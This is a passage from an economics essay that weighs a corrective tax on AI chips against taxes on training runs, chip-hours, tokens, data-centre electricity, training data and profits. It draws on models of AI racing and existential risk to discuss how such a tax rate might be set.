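With competitive sellers, the same tax produced a net gain of $127 million. With one seller, the best policy would be a subsidy of $48,750 per chip, which would lower the price to $15,625, the production cost plus the average harm. No government is likely to pay Nvidia such a subsidy. Even frontier developers, whose chips cause $30,000 of harm each, already face a price equal to production cost plus that harm, so society gains nothing by discouraging their purchases further.

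If every chip did the same harm *e*, the best tax on the single seller would be

*t* = 2 × (*e* − 30,000)

for harms between $30,000 and $60,000. A harm of $50,000 would justify a tax of $40,000, which is still less than the harm. At $60,000, chips would do so much damage that the best policy would be to stop selling them.

The American cement industry is a realistic test of the objection, because it has few producers and emits a lot of carbon dioxide. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, found that charging the industry for the full harm of its emissions would reduce welfare, partly because of market power and partly because production would move to unregulated foreign competitors. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, which summarises this research, reports that all four policies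 studied did more harm than good if a ton of carbon caused less than $40 of harm. Fowlie and colleagues also found that policies designed to limit market power and the shift abroad could raise welfare.

A defender of the chip tax can reply that the harm may be larger than the markup. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, show that a corrective tax can still help under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small. Nvidia's markup is very large, so the harm would have to be very large too. A markup of $30,000 on each of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 comes to $600 billion. Someone who thinks those chips add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion would put the expected harm at $1 trillion, which is more than the markup. Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks would probably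 put it below $600 billion.

I find another reply more persuasive, at least for companies in a race. In Buchanan's argument, a buyer's willingness to pay measures what society gains from the sale. But a frontier developer may want a chip partly to win customers from a rival, and society gains nothing when customers just switch companies. If $12,000 of the $40,000 that a developer will pay reflects business it expects to take from others, losing the sale costs society $18,000 instead of $30,000. The tax then needs to prevent only $18,000 of harm per chip to be worthwhile.

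The markup also varies between chips and over time. Google doesn't charge itself Nvidia's margin on the TPUs it designs for its own data centres, so the objection is weaker for those chips. If competition from AMD and Google lowers Nvidia's prices, sales will rise and the case for a tax will become stronger. When chip factories are already at full capacity, a moderate tax doesn't reduce sales, so it neither causes the loss Buchanan described nor reduces harm.

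Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, reverses Buchanan's reasoning. He asks whether competition authorities should let two producers of something harmful, such as beer, merge if higher prices would reduce consumption and a corrective tax is politically impossible. On this view, Nvidia's margin already acts like a chip tax whose revenue goes to Nvidia's shareholders.

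### Would dearer chips make developers more careful?

So far we have assumed that each chip does a fixed amount of harm. But a developer can also use its chips to make AI safer, and a tax would make that more expensive too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem.

In the model, several developers compete for a prize of fixed size. Each buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Performance and safety are then

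*p* = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ  and  *s* = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves *s* unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, better performance makes safety no harder, and if it is negative, safety improves along with performance. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are safe as well as capable.

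A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance. Its safety level *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody collects the prize and every developer suffers a loss. The developers choose their spending at the same time, and each makes the best choice it can given the others' choices.

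When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α / β

To see why, suppose a price rise makes a developer cut both kinds of spending by the same proportion, multiplying each by *c*. This multiplies its safety odds by *c* raised to the power α − θβ. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but lower performance makes it less likely, and the second effect is larger if θβ is greater than α.

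Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the model's illustrations. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a developer starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and a tax cuts its compute by 9.4 per cent. That chance would fall to about 89.5 per cent if θ is zero, stay the same if θ is 1, and rise to about 90.4 per cent if θ is 2. The tax could therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster, but in this illustration a moderate tax has only a small effect.

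Nobody has measured θ for the dangers that would justify a corrective tax. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely than a weak one, but that alone does not show that θ exceeds α/β. They also cite a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and others, in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size at a similar rate to models trained to be helpful. This is weak evidence against a steep trade-off, because we can infer little from a chatbot's polite refusals about whether a much more capable system would stay under human control.

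In the model, unequal prices can make disaster more or less likely. A large enough subsidy to one developer can reduce the risk as far as the government wishes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy may increase the risk. If the developers differ only in productivity and θ is high, subsidising the more productive one is safer than subsidising its rival, but subsidising neither is safest. Subsidising a developer because it takes safety somewhat more seriously than its competitors can also increase the risk.

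These results matter if a chip tax unintentionally treats developers differently. A tax that did not cover chips that companies design for their own use would give Google an advantage over developers that buy from Nvidia, much like a subsidy. Whether this made the race safer would depend on the size of the advantage, θ and which developer received it.

The model leaves out several things that a real tax would change. It assumes that no developer can enter or leave the race, that compute is the only input, that everyone chooses once, and that the prize is the same size however good the winning system is. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them, so exceptions are possible.

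Because the prize is fixed, racing companies in the model buy less compute when its price rises, contrary to the common belief that they ignore prices. If we leave safety out of the model and consider two identical developers with β = 0.5, each spends one-eighth of the prize on compute, whatever the price, so a 25 per cent price rise makes each buy 20 per cent less. Even a company desperate to win can have a limited budget, but the effect will be smaller if investors respond to higher prices by giving it more money.

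### Which work a developer would cut

A frontier developer can move chips between serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If chips became more expensive, a developer could serve fewer customers and maintain its research. The tax would then do little about dangers that arise during development. The developer could also cut research to keep serving customers, because revenue from them pays for future chips.

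Gan's model concerns a single developer and doesn't include a chip tax, but it can help estimate how much a tax would slow research. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months and a period of very rapid AI progress lasts 18 months. If a tax left the developer with 9.4 per cent less compute throughout, divided among its uses in the same proportions, the period would last about 18.6 months, a little over two weeks longer.

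Those two weeks could reduce the danger or add to it. Gan separates the danger that comes with each step to a more capable model from the danger that builds up while people use existing models. Slower progress leaves the danger from each step unchanged and gives the danger from use longer to build up, but it also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In Gan's model, the speed of safety research depends on its share of the developer's compute, whereas in the model by Jensen and colleagues, safety depends on the amount. A proportional cut in compute therefore looks better in Gan's model, because capability research slows down while safety research continues at full speed.

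A government could avoid some of the problem by spending the revenue on safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones raises this possibility in a 2025 paper about how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In the single-seller example, the tax raises $1.22 billion, which might pay for more safety work than developers would cut. But a government could also fund safety research from general taxation, so this supports the spending more than the tax.

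### Better algorithms instead of more chips

Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, considers a factory whose smoke harms a nearby business. He shows that, except under rather restrictive conditions, the tax should fall on the smoke itself, not on the factory's product, as economists had usually proposed. Chips present a similar problem, since developers can make a dangerous model with many chips and ordinary algorithms or with fewer chips and better algorithms. A chip tax makes the second method more attractive.

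To make up for 9.4 per cent fewer chips, a developer needs algorithms that get about 10 per cent more out of each one. The LessWrong discussion *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* covers estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. At the threefold rate, ordinary progress makes up the difference in 33 days, and at the 60-fold rate in nine. One participant warns that the high estimates may be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests and because test questions leak into the training data.

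The tax would probably speed up work on algorithms that need fewer chips, since each chip saved would be worth more. But developers also need chips to find these algorithms, so the tax would make their experiments more expensive. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

A developer that learns to train a model with fewer chips can use the method forever, and its rivals may copy it. This should also worry supporters of the tax. If the tax encouraged such a discovery, developers in countries without the tax would benefit too, and the method would remain available even if the government later repealed the tax.

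Better algorithms do not fully replace chips for a developer that wants to stay ahead. If everyone's algorithms become twice as good, the company with the most chips still has an advantage. This may be why Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing so quickly even as each calculation achieves more. Under the tax, every developer would still advance, but with somewhat less computing power than it would otherwise have had.

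### The tax and the falling cost of AI

Chip prices would also be rising while the cost of using AI falls rapidly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On a PhD-level science exam, for example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

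A 13-fold annual fall in costs would offset a 25 per cent cost increase in about a month. It would offset the 7 per cent price rise in the single-seller example in ten days, even if that rise were passed on in full to the people running the models.

Other estimates show a slower decline. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) builds a measure closer to an official price index, covering the whole range of models on sale. Zhu finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period.

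| Estimate | Pace of decline | Time to offset a 7% rise | Time to offset a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold a year | 10 days | 32 days |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | 4.7-fold a year | 16 days | 53 days |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold a year | 11 to 15 days | 35 to 51 days |
| Zhu | About 40% a year | 7 weeks | 5 months |

Zhu attributes part of the gap to what each study measures. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can do a job, while a price index has to include the models people buy at every quality level. Zhu also finds no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, although the data on this are limited.

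All these figures are for running models, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* explains that developers often train a smaller model for longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because a small model is cheap to run. This lowers the cost of each answer but raises the cost of training. Competition may also explain some of the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance. As that premium shrinks, prices fall without training becoming cheaper.

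More fundamentally, the 13-fold figure tracks the cost of doing something AI can already do, while a frontier developer is trying to build a model that does something new. The developer may learn a great deal from the methods that made older capabilities cheaper, but it can't wait for the price to fall on a model that nobody has built.

Training costs depend partly on running costs, because developers increasingly use existing models to train new ones. MIRI points out that models that are cheaper to run lower the cost of producing worked examples of good reasoning, which developers use as training data. A rapid fall in running costs should therefore reduce at least some training costs.

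Even if training costs did fall 13-fold a year, the tax would still delay developers. A developer that paid 25 per cent more for compute would reach any given training cost about a month later than it would without the tax. Offsetting a full year's fall would take a tax that made compute 13 times as expensive.

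## Taxes on training runs, compute use and tokens

A chip tax falls on frontier developers and on everyone else who buys the same chips. A government could instead tax large training runs, hours of computing, tokens or electricity, but the argument's fourth premise is that none of these taxes would price the harms of frontier AI better. A good tax base is one that firms can report, officials can check, and firms can't easily reduce without also reducing the harm.

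Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the user when the harm grows with use, as the strain on a power grid does, and taxing production when the harm arises there and is hard to reverse. By this rule, a tax on catastrophic risk belongs close to where developers create their models.

### Training runs

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested taxing training runs, "ideally in super-linear fashion", meaning that the tax would rise faster than the model's size, compute and data. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who wanted a small tax on API calls, the requests that software sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running in unsupervised loops. Mowshowitz objected that this would tax the everyday use of models, where he saw little danger, and leave training untaxed. He also argued that it would encourage developers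 to build the most powerful model possible, because a stronger model gets more out of each taxed call.

A tax on training compute already rises with both model size and the amount of training data. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples compute. An extra tax on model size would mostly encourage developers to train smaller models on more data.

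Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both treated training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and risk. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The American order, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10²⁶.

An invented example shows how a threshold and a rising rate work together. Let *C* be the compute in a training run, in units of 10²⁶ operations, and suppose each unit costs $100 million. Runs of up to one unit are free of tax. Above that, the developer owes

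tax = $5 million × (*C* − 1)²

| Training compute (invented) | Cost of compute | Tax | Tax as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $100 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2 units | $200 million | $5 million | 2.5% |
| 5 units | $500 million | $80 million | 16% |
| 10 units | $1,000 million | $405 million | 40.5% |
| 20 units | $2,000 million | $1,805 million | 90% |

A university would owe nothing, whereas the $5,625 chip tax in the earlier example adds 14 per cent to the price of every chip it buys. But the formula is right only if expected harm rises with training at the same rate as the tax. At 10 units, a little more training adds tax at a rate of $90 million a unit, so it should also add $90 million a unit in expected harm. At 20 units, it should add $190 million a unit. Nobody has measured how expected harm rises with training, and Mowshowitz does not propose a tax rate.

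**Splitting runs.** A developer could reduce its tax by splitting one training run into several. Suppose it trains a model with 5 units of compute, declares it finished, and then starts another run that trains the same model with 5 more. If the law taxes the runs separately, the developer owes $80 million on each, or $160 million in total, instead of the $405 million it would owe on a single 10-unit run. With ten runs of one unit, it owes nothing. Lawmakers can prevent this by taxing all the compute that has gone into a model, and the EU's threshold already refers to cumulative compute. The developer would then owe the remaining $325 million on the second run.

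Cumulative counting can tax small adaptations heavily. A hospital that spends $10,000 adapting a 10-unit model would owe about $9,000, because its small amount of training is counted on top of the original developer's. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on all training would discourage useful adaptations like this. The law would therefore need an exemption for small modifications, and developers would try to make their own work qualify.

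A developer could also train ten specialist models of one unit each and send each question to the relevant specialist. Mowshowitz would probably accept this, since he expects people to dodge a training tax "in ways that we are likely to prefer". His view is reasonable if the ten models together are less dangerous than the single model they replace.

A developer distils a larger model by training a smaller one on the larger model's answers. Suppose the larger model took 10 units of compute and the smaller one takes 0.8, which is below the threshold. If the same company made both, it has already paid $405 million in tax on the larger one. But a rival that collects the answers through a public service pays no tax. If the law added the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, a company that trained a simple customer-service model on a few thousand answers could owe about $405 million. Adding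 only the compute used to produce the answers would be fairer, but it would usually leave the rival below the threshold.

A tax on the main training run alone would encourage developers to do more of the work later. They continue to train a model after the main run, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and they can also let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Suppose a 5-unit model can perform as well as a 10-unit model if the developer spends an extra 0.1 cents on each answer. Without a tax, the smaller model saves $500 million in training, so it is cheaper overall for up to 500 billion answers. The tax raises the saving to $825 million and the limit to 825 billion answers. If the developer chooses the smaller model because of the tax, the training run is smaller, but customers, including criminals, can still buy the same capability.

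Better algorithms also weaken the tax because, as Gordon and Patel note, the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a low-end estimate, the 10-unit model needs 3.3 units after one year and 1.1 after two. The tax on it falls from $405 million to $27 million and then to about $60,000. A leading developer would probably use the savings to train something better and would still owe a lot, while followers would owe little. The lower tax on followers may be roughly right if they add less danger, but it is too low for a follower that releases its model without safeguards.

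The developer would have to report the figures, because only it knows which calculations belonged to which model. The data centre's owner could confirm the total amount of computation but not always what it was for. Mowshowitz argues that large runs are still much easier to detect than everyday use, and that officials who come across a model in use can ask whether anyone paid the tax on it. Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety or other benchmarks, which would tie the tax more closely to the harm. They worry that firms would learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

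A training-run tax therefore targets the danger from developing frontier models much better than a chip tax does. It can spare nearly all harmless buyers and charge the largest projects most. But the developer has a lot of influence over what counts as a run.

### Chip-hours

A government could avoid some of these arguments by charging for every hour that an AI chip works, whatever the chip is doing. Faivre and Cen describe a similar tax on purchases of data-centre computing for both training and inference, which the data-centre operator could collect from its customers. If a chip lasts four years and works 80 per cent of the time, or about 28,000 hours, a charge of 20 cents an hour would raise about as much as the $5,625 chip tax.

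The hourly charge applies to chips that companies bought before the tax began, and each chip's current user pays it. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, for example, Anthropic would have taken over the charge. The government can also set different rates for different users. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that the largest cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or inference.

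Spreading the harms in the earlier example over 28,000 hours gives hourly charges of $1.07 for frontier developers, 18 cents for inference firms and nothing for laboratories. If cloud companies could tell the three groups apart, these charges would remove the whole welfare loss, while the best single chip tax would remove 26 per cent of it. But a frontier developer would have a reason to describe its work as something with a lower charge, and a cloud company gains little by questioning a large customer.

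Companies that own their data centres are harder to reach with a tax on computing. Faivre and Cen expect large firms to build their own to avoid a tax on purchased computing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI already own large data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that they used about half of the compute of the five leading frontier developers. A tax on cloud sales alone could therefore miss up to half of this compute, and it would favour those three companies over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs.

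Faivre and Cen would deal with this by taxing internal use as well, which they say makes sense only with a per-unit tax. A percentage tax requires a price, so the gross receipts tax proposed by Senator Wyden (2026) would be hard to apply to computing that an operator supplies to itself. An hourly charge requires only a record of hours, but for internal use that record comes from the company that owes the tax.

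Officials would also have to decide how much an hour on one chip should count compared with an hour on another, and a chip tax has the same problem. The same records could support tradable compute permits, which limit the amount of computing directly.

Of the taxes considered here, a chip-hour charge with rates that vary by use is probably the best for frontier AI, if the records are reliable. It covers the experiments and later training that a tax on single runs can miss, and it can still spare uses such as weather forecasting. At a flat rate, it is close to a chip tax paid in instalments.

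### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues have the most detailed design for a token tax. They want to protect government revenue and living standards if AI replaces many workers. The tax would be a percentage of what an AI company bills for tokens during inference. Small AI companies and business customers would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so a country with no AI companies could still raise revenue.

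The cloud company that runs the model would work out the tax and report it to the government, using up to three kinds of check:

1. It compares the AI company's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway.
3. As a last resort, outside auditors examine how the model produced its output.

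Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to do the first two reliably, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which raises problems with trade secrets. An AI company can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide some of the tokens a model uses while reasoning. If one company owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to the combined firm, which would then be checking itself.

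They also identify a larger gap in a token tax, which is that a company can download a free model and run it on its own chips without being billed for tokens. Their suggested remedies include an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. To close this gap, governments would thus need to track chips at least as closely as a chip tax requires.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on the number of calculations, although they would accept a combination. Suppose a company finds a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half as many calculations. The tokens replace as much human work as before, but a tax on calculations falls by half. They say the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the price, so it also falls if competition leads the company to pass the saving on to customers.

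It is also unclear what a fixed charge would measure. An AI company can easily count its tokens, although a critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can identify a single token in a digital world where things can be divided and rearranged endlessly. But the count depends on how the company divides up text, and the same sentence may need more tokens in one language than in another.

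American lawmakers have tried to get round this by combining two tax bases in the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Casar and two colleagues introduced on 6 August. Firms that develop the underlying models or sell access to them would pay the tax, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, whichever is greater. These starting rates apply when unemployment is 5 per cent or less.

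The token charge is the larger of the two only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its revenue. A company with many free users, for example, might process tokens worth $300 million but earn only $100 million. It would then owe $6 million on the tokens rather than $3 million on the revenue. A company that sold all its tokens at market prices would pay the revenue tax. Casar argues in *Tax AI, Create Jobs* that the tax should also measure the computing power used to train and run the models, so that companies cannot game the token count.

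None of these designs does much about catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or API calls misses most of the work that produces a new model. It addresses misuse slightly better, because misuse happens during inference, but the tax is tiny compared with what a criminal stands to gain. If a gang spends $200 on tokens for a fraud it expects to bring in $50,000, a 10 per cent tax adds $20. Mowshowitz similarly argues that API calls are rarely the main cost of AI programs that act on their own, so only a prohibitive tax would stop them. He also asks who would collect the tax from a system that had escaped human control.

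### Why the business exemption defeats correction

Irwin and colleagues take the exemption for business customers from Korinek and Lockwood, whose theory favours taxing consumption as long as people do most of the consuming. The exemption makes sense for a government that wants revenue, because it avoids the waste caused by taxing inputs.

Exempting the tokens that businesses buy does not work for a tax meant to price harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a translation company uses $1,000 of tokens to produce translations that it sells to the public for $5,000, and that the tokens do $100 of harm to outsiders. A 10 per cent tax on what consumers buy raises $500, but it gives the company no reason to take the harm into account, because its customers would pay the same $500 if it used human translators. A carbon tax that exempted power stations and factories would fail in the same way.

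The exemption is even worse suited to the danger from frontier development. A developer that uses its own model to write code for the next one would owe nothing, because those tokens are a business input, while a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax. Yet people who fear a loss of control worry particularly about developers using models in this way.

A government could create a corrective tax on inference by removing the exemption and taxing all tokens. Gordon and Patel object that such a tax would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. A single tax on chips has the same fault, but it also covers training.

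### Data-centre electricity

Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use between July 2026 and the end of June 2028. Power companies list the tax separately on their bills. Operators that generate their own power must report how much they use, and state agencies check the figures. The data-centre research group Uptime Institute notes that operators therefore cannot avoid the tax by generating power on site.

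Most of the information for the tax on data center power consumption comes from ordinary electricity meters, but collection has still started badly. State officials say they collected about $26 million of the roughly $100 million that the tax should have raised for July and August (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Some of the gap may be due to late payment.

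Electricity is a natural tax base for local energy costs, because an operator that uses less power pays less tax and puts less strain on the grid. Virginia's electricity tax is still fairly crude, because the rate is no higher on hot afternoons when the grid is close to its limit, or in places where power lines are congested.

The state also keeps no more than $600 million a year from the tax and returns any excess to the operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. If data centres used 80 billion, refunds would reduce the average rate to about 0.75 cents, ignoring administrative costs. Above the limit, the more electricity the industry used, the less it would pay per kilowatt-hour. The limit is a sensible way to promise companies a maximum bill, but the rate of a corrective tax should not fall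 as the harm grows.

The tax would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts all year. Virginia's tax on that electricity is $135 a year, or about $540 over four years. A frontier developer's chip does $30,000 of harm in the earlier example. To collect that much over four years, Virginia would have to charge 61 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 56 times its current rate. Banks, hospitals and video services that use the same data centres would pay that rate too.

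Faivre and Cen discuss limiting such a tax to AI, but they find it difficult to define what counts as AI. A search engine, for instance, may produce data that someone later uses to train a model. One of their suggestions is to tax all the data-centre activity of any firm that advertises an "AI product". This would discourage exaggerated advertising, but it would not distinguish a frontier laboratory from a company that sells an AI-powered calendar.

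### Training data and profits

A tax on training data would suit harms to writers, artists and people whose personal information ends up in a model. Ramzanali lists three such taxes, on AI developers, online platforms and companies that trade in personal data. The quantity of data is a poor proxy for danger, although it has grown along with the models. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3 at about 240 billion tokens and that of the more recent Llama 3 at 15 trillion. But a developer could reduce its tax without making its model safer, by using the same text several times or by generating text with another model. The tax would also be the same on a million pages of old novels as on a million pages about dangerous viruses. Even for writers and artists, a licence fee is more direct, because it pays the people whose work the developer used.

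Faivre and Cen consider taxes on unusually high profits in response to the risks of large models, because such taxes fall on the firms that gain most and do not depend on a technical threshold. They concede that these taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. A company that cancelled a dangerous project would save no tax unless the project was profitable, and Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. In theory, a profit tax could slow a race by making winning less valuable. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, two identical developers each spend an eighth of the prize on compute, so if the government took 40 per cent of the prize, each would spend 40 per cent less. But spending would fall only if the developers could not deduct the full cost of the compute. A full deduction, which makes a profit tax efficient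 for raising revenue, would leave their spending unchanged.

### Comparing the bases

| Tax base | Danger from developing frontier models | Misuse | Local energy costs | Lost wages and tax revenue | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | Loose fit, but covers all stages of development | Loose fit | Loose fit | Poor, because it taxes inputs | Buying chips that the tax undercharges |
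| Large training runs | Close fit | Indirect | Poor | Poor | Splitting runs, distilling, longer inference |
| Chip-hours | Close fit if rates vary by use | Loose fit | Fair | Poor, because it taxes inputs | Mislabelling work, misreporting internal use |
| Tokens | Misses most training | Loose fit | Loose fit | Good if businesses are exempt | Running models privately |
| Data-centre electricity | Very loose fit | Very loose fit | Close fit | Modest revenue | Moving to another state or country |
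| Training data | Very loose fit | Very loose fit | None | Poor | Reusing or generating data |
| High profits | Does not price it | None | None | Good once firms are profitable | Moving profits abroad |

A chip tax is not the best choice for most of these harms. A tax on electricity would better address local energy costs, and taxes on consumption or profits would be better for replacing lost revenue. None of these taxes would do much to reduce misuse, because attackers care little about the price of computing.

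The remaining harm that a chip tax might price is the danger from developing frontier models, including the effect of racing. A chip-hour charge with rates that vary by use, or a tax on large training runs, would be better if officials can reliably find out how companies use their chips. Otherwise, the chip tax is probably the best of these options. It covers a company's own data centre as easily as a rented one, and a developer can't avoid it by splitting a run in two or calling the second half an experiment, because it still needs the chips. The drawback is that most of the tax falls on people other than frontier developers.

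Another reason to tax chips, according to Mowshowitz, is that the tax would create a way to track them. Officials could use the records to check claims about training runs and chip-hours, and to find the private servers that a token tax misses. But a government could require companies to register their chips without taxing them. A register good enough to show who was using the chips and for what would also remove the main reason to prefer a chip tax to a better-targeted one.

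## Setting the rate, and whether a cap or liability works better

To set a corrective chip tax, a government has to put a dollar figure on the harm from one more chip. The fifth premise is that it can do this well enough for a tax to work better than a cap or legal liability. Catastrophe is the hardest harm to price, and most of the case for the tax depends on it.

### From a risk to a rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies buy 10 million AI chips in a year, and that these chips raise the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The chips then raise the expected loss by $100 billion, or $10,000 per chip.

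| Added chance of disaster (invented) | Expected loss | Tax per chip | Share of a $40,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $10 billion | $1,000 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 points | $100 billion | $10,000 | 25% |
| 1 point | $1 trillion | $100,000 | 250% |

Few buyers would notice the lowest rate, and the highest would end most chip sales. A finance ministry cannot tell which row is right.

Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. To set a tax, officials would also need to know how many chips contribute to the risk. Given a 5 per cent risk of a $100 trillion disaster, the rate is again $10,000 per chip if 500 million chips contribute, but $1,000 if 5 billion do. Both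 figures are averages, whereas the tax should reflect the harm from one more chip, weighted by how strongly each buyer responds to the price.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths, not much more than the 7 million that Jones gives for Covid-19 worldwide. If humanity went extinct, the deaths of 340 million Americans alone would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, which would raise every rate in the table 34-fold. Even an added risk of 0.01 points would then justify a tax of $34,000.

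### What Jones's models imply

Jones uses the same $10 million to ask how much a country should spend on making AI safer. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. In the model, the best level of spending satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

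In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the ten years if only people alive today count, or 29.5 per cent if a future population of the same size counts too.

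Since these inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

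These are spending levels, but a corrective tax depends on how much harm each additional chip does. If safety research achieved nothing, optimal spending on it in Jones's model would be zero, but each chip would still do as much harm. Buying fewer chips might then be the only way to reduce the risk, and the case for a tax would be stronger.

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), weighs the risk against the benefits. It supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

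| γ | Largest acceptable risk with faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives would justify much larger risks, because the gain and the potential loss are then both measured in years of life.

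Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the model's advice. In a simpler version with γ equal to 1, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 per cent a year, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, it should switch the AI off at once. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer.

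A tax authority can't use these percentages directly, because they compare having AI with not having it, while the correct tax depends on the effects of one more chip. They do show how much the benefits to outsiders could matter. If research that earns the chips' buyer nothing helps people live longer, that benefit reduces the correct tax, and could reduce it to zero if each life is valued at $10 million.

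### Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps

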